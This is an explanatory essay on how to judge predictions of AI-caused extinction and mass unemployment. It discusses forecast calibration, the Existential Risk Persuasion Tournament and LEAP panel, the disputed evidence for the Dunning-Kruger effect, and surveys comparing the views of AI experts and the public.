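# Predictions of AI Catastrophe and Mass Unemployment: Incentives, Overconfidence and Expertise in the Public Debate

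## What has been predicted, and what would make a prediction mistaken or motivated?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, executives, researchers and commentators have made two kinds of alarming prediction about artificial intelligence (AI). One is that AI will kill most or all people, or permanently end human control over the future. The other is that AI will do so many jobs so cheaply that a large part of the population will be unable to find a job. Critics answer that the people who make these predictions stand to gain from them, are too sure of themselves, or do not know the subject. These criticisms are claims about how the forecasts were made, and like the forecasts, they can be right or wrong.

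In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI would bring about an existential catastrophe by about 2120. Ord defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a permanent loss of human control. People now use "p(doom)" for a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Ord's figure is alarming, but it also implies a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe. Some predictions about work are blunter. In August 2025, a social-media user wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, replied that the estimate was "about right".

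Some people reject all of these predictions. James Lewis, then a senior vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the talk of an existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He was almost as dismissive of fears about unemployment, saying that some jobs disappear and more appear.

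Lewis treats the two fears together, as many people do, but they need different evidence. Governments count the unemployed every month, and economists can study two centuries of earlier machines, but human extinction has no precedent. Neither claim implies the other. AI could take over most paid work without physically harming anyone, and a terrorist could use it to make a pathogen while employment is full. So a reader who decides that the jobs forecasts are overblown has learned little about the extinction forecasts.

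### Four ways for a forecast to go wrong

Suppose four people each say there is a 90% chance that AI will put a fifth of office workers out of work by 2030, and in 2030 office employment has not fallen.

- An economist had extended a trend that had held for years, and the trend broke. This is honest error.
- An engineer had evidence that would have justified perhaps 60%, and felt much surer than that. This is overconfidence.
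- The founder of an office-automation company wanted the forecast to be true, went easy on the evidence for it and hard on the evidence against it, and ended up sincerely believing it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.
- A fund manager privately put the chance at 30% and said 90% on television, because bold forecasts bring in clients. This is strategic exaggeration.

All four people made the same forecast, but they differ in the evidence they had, what they privately believed and how they came to believe it. The forecast alone doesn't reveal these differences, so telling the cases apart requires other information. A long record of the engineer's forecasts would show too many that were confident and wrong. The founder's errors would tend to favour the company's interests and might shrink on questions where the company has no stake. The fund manager's emails or investments might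 reveal the private estimate of 30%. In practice the cases overlap, because wanting something to be true can make someone too sure of it.

The same four explanations also fit someone who gives mass unemployment a 1% chance and then sees it happen. They fit Lewis too, who argues that companies and commentators on the other side have found that predicting apocalypse wins attention and audience share. Lewis is accusing them of strategic exaggeration, or something close to it, but gives no evidence of any named speaker's private beliefs or forecasting record. Lewis assumes the predictions are mistaken and tries only to explain why people make them.

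Lewis's other argument is better because it appeals to a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar past cases. Earlier panics about famine, overpopulation and oil came to nothing. But one item on the list shows how hard such predictions are to score. In 2019 a pundit warned of a coming pandemic with a rapid death toll in the tens of millions, and CSIS's essay counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. The pandemic did come within months, though, and 7 million is roughly the count of confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Whether the pundit was badly wrong or wrong by a modest factor depends on which deaths are counted, and nobody settled that beforehand.

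### Forecasts that someone can score

A resolvable forecast has a date and a criterion that lets anyone check later whether it came true. Such forecasts are harder to write than they seem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a repeated survey of AI forecasts. The researchers wrote detailed criteria in advance but still had to discard a question about how much class time American pupils would spend with AI tools, because respondents had read it in opposing ways.

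Good criteria can also produce rulings that seem pedantic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes a question on when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two models from the AI company Anthropic. The institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. Some may think the criterion too narrow, but it was clear enough that forecasters could not dispute afterwards what it was.

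Vague words let a speaker avoid all this. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, but he gave no probability. "Could" is consistent with a 2% chance or an 80% chance, so the speaker would not be wrong if unemployment stayed at 4%, yet would seem to have foreseen a rise to 15%. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) identifies the same problem in the phrase "AI risk is high", which one listener may take to mean 2%, a high figure given the stakes, and another 40% or 80%. Lewis's "nonsense" has a similar defect, since it presumably means a probability near zero but doesn't specify a period.

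Shared definitions do not end the dispute over when AI will match human workers. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions, but find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Once the outcomes of probability forecasts are known, one can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 90% chance, about nine in ten of them happen. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

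Suppose three forecasters predict the same ten events, and six of the events happen. The first forecaster gave each event a 90% chance, the second gave each 60%, and the third, who had no view either way, gave each 50%.

| Forecast for every event | Score on each of the six that happened | Score on each of the four that did not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
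| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confident forecaster was on the right side of the question six times out of ten and still did worse than the one who shrugged. When someone gives the same probability *p* to every event, and a share *f* of the events happens, the average score works out as

*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)².

Here the first term is 0.24, the lowest score possible for a forecaster who gives every event the same probability. The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, which is zero for the forecaster at 60% and 0.09 for the one at 90%. Skill also includes telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. A person who gave 90% to the six that happened and 10% to the four that did not would score 0.01.

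If the ten events that the forecaster put at 90% really had that chance and were independent, six or fewer would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The ten forecasts are therefore fair evidence of overconfidence, but a single failed forecast would not be, because an event with a true chance of 90% fails to happen one time in ten.

A single outcome tells us even less when the probabilities are low. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 10% chance by a certain date, another gives it 1%, and the date passes without one. The first person gave this outcome a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is on one view than on the other) is only 1.1. Someone who trusted the two equally beforehand should now favour the second by about 52 to 48. It would take about two dozen comparable dates without a disaster to favour the second person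 ten to one, whereas a single disaster would favour the first by that much. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence against a 10% forecast, though it would be strong evidence against a 99% forecast.

### Three things that people call overconfidence

*The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had been calling "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a commentator remembers getting eight of ten past forecasts right but got five. Overplacement is overrating one's rank, as when most members of a panel believe that they forecast better than the panel's average member. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is accurate. The forecaster at 90% in the example above was overprecise, and so is a person who is 90% sure that some machine will arrive between 2027 and 2029 when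 the evidence allows anything from 2026 to 2060.

A person can be overconfident in one of these three ways and underconfident in another. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people tend to overestimate their own scores while ranking themselves too low. Their explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Suppose everyone expects to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 2. Each person notices the difficulty and lowers their guess about their own score to 4, but their guess about the others only to 4.5. Everyone has overestimated their own score, yet thinks they did worse than average. On easy tasks the pattern reverses. Overprecision was the most persistent of the three.

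This distinction matters for predictions about AI because a forecast can display only overprecision. The other two kinds of overconfidence concern how speakers judge themselves. Someone who says "I'm no expert, but there is simply no chance of that" is modest about how they compare with others but may be wildly overprecise. Critics of alarming forecasts often invoke the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly at a task overrate their performance at it more than others do. That effect concerns self-assessment, so a high p(doom) by itself is not an example of it.

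### Two attempts to collect better forecasts

Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect AI forecasts that people could compare and, where possible, score. Both drew on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Most had finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the rest had done very well on a public forecasting site. The questions covered topics such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Later work found that their accuracy lasted for several years, but Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, cautions that there is limited evidence that it extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

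The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or biological risk. In their recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Ord's category is wider than extinction, but it does not necessarily include the death of a tenth of humanity, since the survivors might recover.

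Participants first forecast alone, then revised their answers in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' conclusions. Everyone answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction, with dates up to 2100, and a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and wrote out their reasons.

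The XPT's organisers set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030 on the short-run questions, but a bonus due in 2100 would motivate nobody. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly for that reason, and had proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. Karger described a trial with 1,500 members of the public, on short-run questions with known answers. Those who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups beat people with no incentive. The method depends on whose answers people have to predict, since a person guessing what a random stranger thinks may do best to say 50%. In the XPT, participants gave their own long-run probabilities unpaid, and separately predicted the answers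 of the superforecasters and the experts. The published figures are mainly the unpaid ones, so the scoring rule did not directly reward anyone for stating an accurate chance of extinction.

The sample was also unusual in ways that could have affected the results. Karger called it a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the task. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an Effective Altruism meetup. Many people in that movement work on existential risk. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thought the dropouts were a serious problem for measuring who changed their mind, but a smaller one for the overall numbers, because everyone had first forecast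 independently.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Its first three rounds included 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each round has five or six questions, with background data and criteria attached. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a middle estimate, a value the respondent thinks the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and one it has a 25% chance of exceeding, which can reveal overprecision. Experts receive about $167 per survey. Here too, people with ties to Effective Altruism were more likely to respond, making up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents, while employees of the top AI companies made up a smaller share of respondents than of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted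 the answers to correct for this and found the main results unchanged.

Many LEAP questions resolve within a few years, so the panel can build the record of resolved forecasts that calibration requires and that, as Sarma and colleagues complain, AI forecasting still lacks. LEAP also offers accuracy prizes based on rules such as the Brier score, under which forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues warn in a footnote that this incentive can fail if large prizes go only to the top performers. If fifty contestants all believe that an event has a 60% chance, and only the best score wins a prize, a contestant who reports 100% while the rest report 60% worsens their expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.40 but has a 60% chance of winning outright. If all fifty report honestly, they tie and each gets a fiftieth of the prize. When the panel's first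 results came out in November 2025, the institute had not yet published the full formula for its prizes.

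## Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real, and what does it show?

The Dunning-Kruger effect comes from experiments in which students took short tests and guessed how well they had done, not from studies of forecasting. Psychologists still disagree about why the students guessed as they did, and the answer affects what critics can mean when they call a public forecaster "a case of Dunning-Kruger".

### The four original studies

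Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first study, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored well if their ratings agreed with those of professional comedians. The second used 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the third used 20 grammar questions. In the fourth, students chose which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as that every card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other.

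The students also rated their ability as a percentile, meaning the share of their peers they thought they would beat. Kruger and Dunning then sorted the students into quarters by test score.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's score (percentile) | Bottom quarter's self-rating | Top quarter's score (percentile) | Top quarter's self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | in a graph only | in a graph only |
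| Logic | 45 | 12 | 68 | 86 | 74 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 89 | 72 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 55 | 90 | 76 |

On average, the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. They also overestimated their raw scores. On the logic test, they averaged 9.6 correct answers and thought they had 14.2. On the card puzzles, they solved an average of 0.3 out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5.

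Kruger and Dunning explained this by a "dual burden". People who lack a skill make mistakes, and they don't notice them because spotting the mistakes takes the same skill. For example, someone who doesn't know a grammar rule will break it and see nothing wrong when they reread the sentence.

Two further experiments supported the explanation. Some weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back the top and bottom quarters of scorers and asked them to mark five other students' papers. The top quarter's marks correlated 0.66 with the true scores and the bottom quarter's only 0.37 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). After seeing the other papers, the top quarter raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that everyone found the test as easy as they did. The bottom quarter did not lower their estimates, although they saw the same range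 of papers.

In the other experiment, after the students had done the card puzzles, half had a lesson of about ten minutes in how to solve such puzzles, while the rest did an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers. Bottom-quarter students who had the lesson lowered their estimate of their score from 5.3 to 1.0, while those without it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Online accounts of the effect often include a graph on which a beginner's confidence rises quickly to a peak called "Mount Stupid", collapses, and slowly recovers as the person becomes an expert. That curve is not in Kruger and Dunning's paper, whose graphs compare people with different scores on the same test and don't follow anyone's confidence over years of learning. When Kruger and Dunning did teach weak students something, those students became less confident.

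The top quarter rated their ability higher than the bottom quarter did in every row of the table that has figures for both groups. The closest thing to an exception is the logic test, where the two groups guessed nearly the same raw score, 14.2 for the bottom quarter and 14.0 for the top. The effect refers only to the gap between self-rating and score, which was much larger in the bottom quarter.

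### The statistical objection

The same gap can appear even if unskilled people are no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. One reason is luck. Suppose every student in a large class has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right, and knows it, so everyone expects a score of 10. By chance alone, the bottom quarter will average about 7 and the top quarter about 13. A researcher who sorts the students by score will conclude that the bottom quarter overrated themselves by about three points and the top quarter underrated themselves by as much, even though every student judged their own ability correctly.

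Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two measurements are only loosely related, people chosen for an extreme value on one will usually be less extreme on the other. Luck in the test score loosens the relation between score and self-rating. So does poor self-knowledge, since people who know little about where they rank will give similar answers whether they rank high or low.

Regression alone would make the errors at the top and bottom about equal, but people also tend to think that they are better than average. To see how this changes the picture, suppose that everyone guesses their percentile by the same rule:

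guess = 65 + 0.2 × (true percentile − 50).

The 65 means that a person who is exactly average claims to beat 65% of the others. The 0.2 means that someone who ranks ten points higher than another person guesses only two points higher.

| Quarter | True percentile (average) | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
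| Top | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

This closely resembles the 1999 results, even though nobody in the example is especially blind to their own ability. Everyone overrates themselves a little and knows little about their rank, which produces a large error for people at the bottom and happens to produce a nearly correct answer for people in the third quarter. *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (Gaze, 2023) describes a more extreme demonstration using random data for 1,154 fictional people. Purely random self-ratings average about 50 in every quarter, so the bottom quarter seem to overrate themselves and the top quarter seem to underrate themselves.

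Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that regression should make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong about themselves, whereas their bottom quarter was nearly four times as far off as the top. That answers an objection based on regression alone. But if people also generally overrate themselves, as in the table, the bottom quarter is three times as far off as the top.

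The lesson on card puzzles is much better evidence for their view. It came after the test, so luck in the scores cannot explain why the weak students who had the lesson lowered their estimates while the weak students who did not have it kept theirs up. Evidently they had missed their mistakes because they lacked the knowledge to see them. However, the bottom quarter got almost all of these puzzles wrong, and it is unclear how much of the gap on the other three tests had the same cause.

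### Are low scorers worse judges of themselves?

Critics and defenders mostly agree that low scorers, as a group, overrate themselves. They disagree about whether low scorers are worse at judging their own performance, as the dual burden implies, or merely have more room to overestimate it.

In 2020 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski proposed two ways to test whether the Dunning-Kruger effect is real. If less intelligent people have less insight into their intelligence, their self-ratings should scatter more widely around the general trend, and the trend should be curved rather than straight. They gave 929 people an intelligence test and asked them to rate their own intelligence relative to other people's on a 25-point scale. The scatter was about the same at every level of ability (its correlation with measured IQ was −0.05), and the trend was straight. They concluded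 that the effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected to how the two researchers had converted self-ratings on a 25-box scale into IQ scores. They counted each box as five IQ points, so box 20 became an IQ of 135, which only about 1% of people exceed. Hiller thinks a person who marks box 20 more likely means "smarter than about 80% of people", an IQ of about 112. The original conversion could hide overconfidence at the low end. Someone with a true IQ of 84.5 who marks box 10 overrates themselves by half a point on that conversion and by about 11 points on Hiller's. Hiller admits to not having tested what people mean by the boxes.

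Gignac and Zajenkowski replied in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) that they had reanalysed their data with Hiller's conversion and still found no evidence of the effect. This resolves Hiller's specific complaint, but not the general problem that a row of response boxes has no natural unit. Curtis Dunkel and colleagues had meanwhile tried to replicate the 2020 study by asking people two questions about their own intelligence, with answers such as "slightly above average". As Hiller noted, those answers are just as hard to convert into IQ points.

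Asking people how many questions they got right avoids this difficulty. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, did this with far more people than the original studies. They recruited about 4,000 people online for a grammar test and about 4,000 for a logic test, with questions as close as possible to the 1999 ones. After exclusions, they analysed results from 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic.

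They compared two models of how people estimate their own performance. In both, a person starts with a belief about their ability and adjusts it by judging whether each of their answers is right. Suppose someone gets 5 of 20 questions right and misjudges 45% of their answers. On average, they will recognise 2.75 of their correct answers and mistake 6.75 of their wrong ones for correct, for a total of 9.5. Someone who gets 15 right, with the same error rate, will count 10.5. Thus people who are equally bad at judging their answers will produce a pattern like the one found in 1999, even without the influence of their prior beliefs.

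One model gave everyone the same error rate, and the other let the rate fall as scores rose, as the dual burden implies. The second model fitted better on both tests, but it reduced the total squared error by only 1% to 2%. On the grammar test, the estimated error rate fell from 45% for a person with no correct answers to 35% for a person with a perfect score. On the logic test, it fell from 50%, no better than chance, to 35%. Low scorers were worse at spotting their own mistakes, though high scorers were also poor at it. The samples were large enough for Jansen and colleagues to be confident of a difference that would be hard to notice in any one person.

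Luck is still a problem. Jansen and colleagues used the test score as their best measure of ability, and each question had five options. Someone who guesses every answer will average 4 out of 20, so the difference between scores of 2 and 5 may not reflect ability at all. Critics also object to "double-dipping", where a researcher uses one score both to sort people into skilled and unskilled and to decide how wrong their self-ratings were. A defender of the effect replied in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, that such critics discuss only a small part of more than 20 years of research and ignore studies that contradict them.

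A measure of ability that draws on many tests reduces the role of luck. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, built one from 18 tests that a nationally representative group of British children took at ages 5, 10 and 16. They compared it with the children's ratings of their own school performance and cleverness at 10 and 16. Using the same models as the 2020 study and Dunkel's replication, they found that self-ratings tracked ability less closely among the less able, as Kruger and Dunning would predict. Males tended to overrate themselves and females to underrate themselves, but the effect did not differ by sex. However, ratings of one's own cleverness have the same problem of units that Hiller described.

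Chris Dawson and David de Meza reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the University of Bath, where Dawson works, they reanalysed large replication datasets covering thousands of people with a method that allows for randomness in both test scores and people's predictions of those scores. After this correction, more able people were more overconfident. They suggest that people express confidence partly to signal abilities that others can't see, and that able people have the most to gain from doing so.

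Some of these findings could be true together. An able person might catch more of their own mistakes than a weak one, as Jansen and colleagues found, and still have a more inflated general opinion of themselves. But none of the findings gives much support to the popular claim that confidence is a sign of incompetence. If low scorers are especially unaware of their own weaknesses, the effect seems modest, and researchers who correct for luck in different ways disagree about whether low or high scorers are more overconfident.

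### Overrating oneself with the help of AI

A more recent study tested people using AI, though it is easily mistaken for evidence about AI experts. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked 246 people to answer 20 LSAT logic questions with the help of ChatGPT. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. Unaided people in Jansen and colleagues' logic study averaged 9.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, so the participants slightly lowered its score on average.

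The second experiment recruited 500 people, of whom the researchers analysed 452, and offered a small bonus for accurate self-estimates.

| Group | People | Correct answers | Own estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

So people who worked without AI overrated themselves just as much, and the offer of a bonus did not cure either group.

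Most of the publicity concerned AI literacy. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire, and those who claimed more technical understanding overrated their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people, and Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about it. Self-rated skill at using AI in practice had no reliable relation to overestimation in either experiment.

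The word "brings" also implies a cause, which the study could not establish. People who rate their technical understanding highly may simply rate themselves highly on everything, including logic tests. The researchers could not check whether such people also overrate themselves without AI, because they did not give the literacy questionnaire to the group that worked without it. The participants were members of the public judging their own logic scores. The study contains no forecasts about AI and does not compare AI researchers with anyone else.

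Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among AI users. They mean that, in their statistical model, weaker performers' estimates of their own performance were noisier than stronger performers' among people without AI, but not among AI users. The bottom quarter of AI users still overrated themselves more than the top quarter did. In the first experiment, about 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer, which leaves less individual skill for a test to measure. The researchers acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how they were doing.

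### What the effect can say about one commentator

Kruger and Dunning needed each student's score and the student's own estimate of it, for both weaker and stronger students, to show that the weaker ones overrated themselves more. A commentator who says that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 has provided neither number, because the forecast can't be scored yet and isn't a self-assessment. The same is true of someone who says that there is no danger at all. Whether people who know less about AI are more afraid of it is a separate question for surveys.

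In the original studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect, students who thought they had done well had, if anything, done better than the rest, so the effect doesn't support critics who infer that someone is unskilled because they are very confident. Confidence was a fair sign of skill on the grammar test and the card puzzles, where students' guesses at their raw scores had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with their true scores. It was close to useless on the LSAT questions, where all the correlations between self-rating and score were between 0.05 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 45.

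Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim to tasks where knowing the rules is most of the skill, such as grammar or logic. They did not expect the effect in golf, where a player can know what a good shot looks like and see that their own was bad. People must also know enough to think that they could answer, which is why few people overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs.

Forecasting the effects of AI clearly meets the last condition, since almost everyone has an opinion. It is less obvious that knowing about AI is most of the skill. An engineer who understands how a model works may know little about labour markets, and an economist may have the opposite problem, so either could be the unskilled one, depending on the question. Forecasters also get much less feedback than golfers do, because the outcome may be decades away. This makes it easier to keep an inflated view of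 one's own judgement and harder for others to show that it is inflated.

Researchers could test for the effect among AI forecasters by asking them to estimate their own accuracy on many resolved questions, then checking whether the least accurate overrate themselves the most. The LEAP panel may eventually have enough resolved questions for this. A positive result would describe an average, and some inaccurate forecasters would still know that they were inaccurate.

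A simpler check for a single commentator is to compare their claimed record with their actual one. If the claimed record is better, they have overstated their accuracy, whether because they lack the skill to see their own errors, remember their record too favorably or want to impress clients.

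## Do people who know less about AI predict more disaster?

It depends on the disaster. The public worries much more than AI experts do about losing jobs to AI, which fits the claim that knowing less about AI makes people more alarmed. But when researchers asked for the probability of an AI accident or attack that kills dozens of people or costs $100 billion, the public's estimate was little more than half the experts'.

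### Where the public is more worried

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares Pew's 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| Highly worried about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly worried about losing human connection | 57% | 37% |
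| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Highly worried about bias | 55% | 55% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |

The experts were about as worried as everyone else about bias and inaccurate information. Among these specific worries, the gap was widest over jobs.

The public's fear for jobs doesn't seem to come from overestimating what AI can do. For example, 51% of the experts thought that AI would drive people around better than human drivers do, compared with 19% of the public, yet the experts were less worried about jobs. They may have understood the economy better, or they may have felt safer in it, since 76% of them expected AI to benefit them personally. A call-centre worker who knows nothing about neural networks may still be right to fear being replaced.

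The experts also differed from one another in ways that knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain. Female experts were about twice as likely as male experts to be more concerned than excited (24% against 11%). Sixty percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

A German study found a similar gap between experts and the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, such as AI that "creates many jobs" or "considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of them on how likely they were within ten years, how risky and how useful they were, and how good or bad they were overall. The experts thought the developments more likely than the public did,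 but also less risky and more useful. The final version appeared in *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

Part of this disagreement is about values. In the overall ratings, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. Suppose a member of the public and an expert agree that a development scores 4 for benefit and 6 for risk. The net score is 4 − 3 = 1 with the public's weights and 4 − 2 = 2 with the experts'. Teaching the member of the public more about AI might not change their net score, because the two already agree about what AI will do.

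Experts also differ from the public more over AI's benefits than over its harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared their mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers around the world with a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public, and fewer than 1% of the researchers, thought AI could not have any positive effect on people's lives. Among the researchers, 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Luye Bao and others in which 41% of AI scientists, but 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits.

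Experts can be more favourable to AI without thinking it safe. It is also unclear whether learning about AI reassures ordinary people. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI, and another in which people more familiar with AI trusted it more.

### Where the experts are more worried

None of those surveys asked the public for the probability of a disaster. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely AI was, by the end of 2050, to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The median answer was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. If the risk were the same every year, the public's median would equal about 1.7% a year and the experts' about 3.9%.

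This is evidence against the idea that people predict disaster because they know little about AI. The forecasters most often expected such an event to result from AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Someone who has never thought about how power grids use software might not consider either.

However, fifty deaths is fewer than in many plane crashes, so a person could think such an event almost certain without fearing for humanity. The same experts gave far lower probabilities that AI would kill a tenth of the world's population. It is also too early to know whose forecast is best. If the fifty-death event has not happened by 2050, the public will have the best Brier score of the three groups.

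Researchers and the public may have similar views on whether to slow AI down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports five American polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differed, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

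Some of the people warning about AI build it themselves. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Critics can question the signatories' motives or judgement, but they can hardly claim that these people know little about AI. The signatories were self-selected, however, so the statement doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

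A group whose members chose to take part can be far more alarmed about AI than the population they come from. Before a public event at Harvard University on the existential risk from AI, the audience filled in a questionnaire. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparable was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The two surveys differed in wording and date, but people who fear AI are also more likely to attend an event about its risks.

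### What AI researchers say about extinction

The 2023 figures come from a series of surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of the 2,778 people who responded in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

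AI Impacts ran the next wave of the survey in 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

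So alarm is common among AI researchers, if these surveys can be trusted. Critics object to both their wording and their sampling.

Wording affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues point out that the 2023 survey asked about the arrival of human-level AI in two ways, one of them in terms of the full automation of labour, and the median answers were more than 69 years apart. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty, and leaves no room for other concerns. They also note that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

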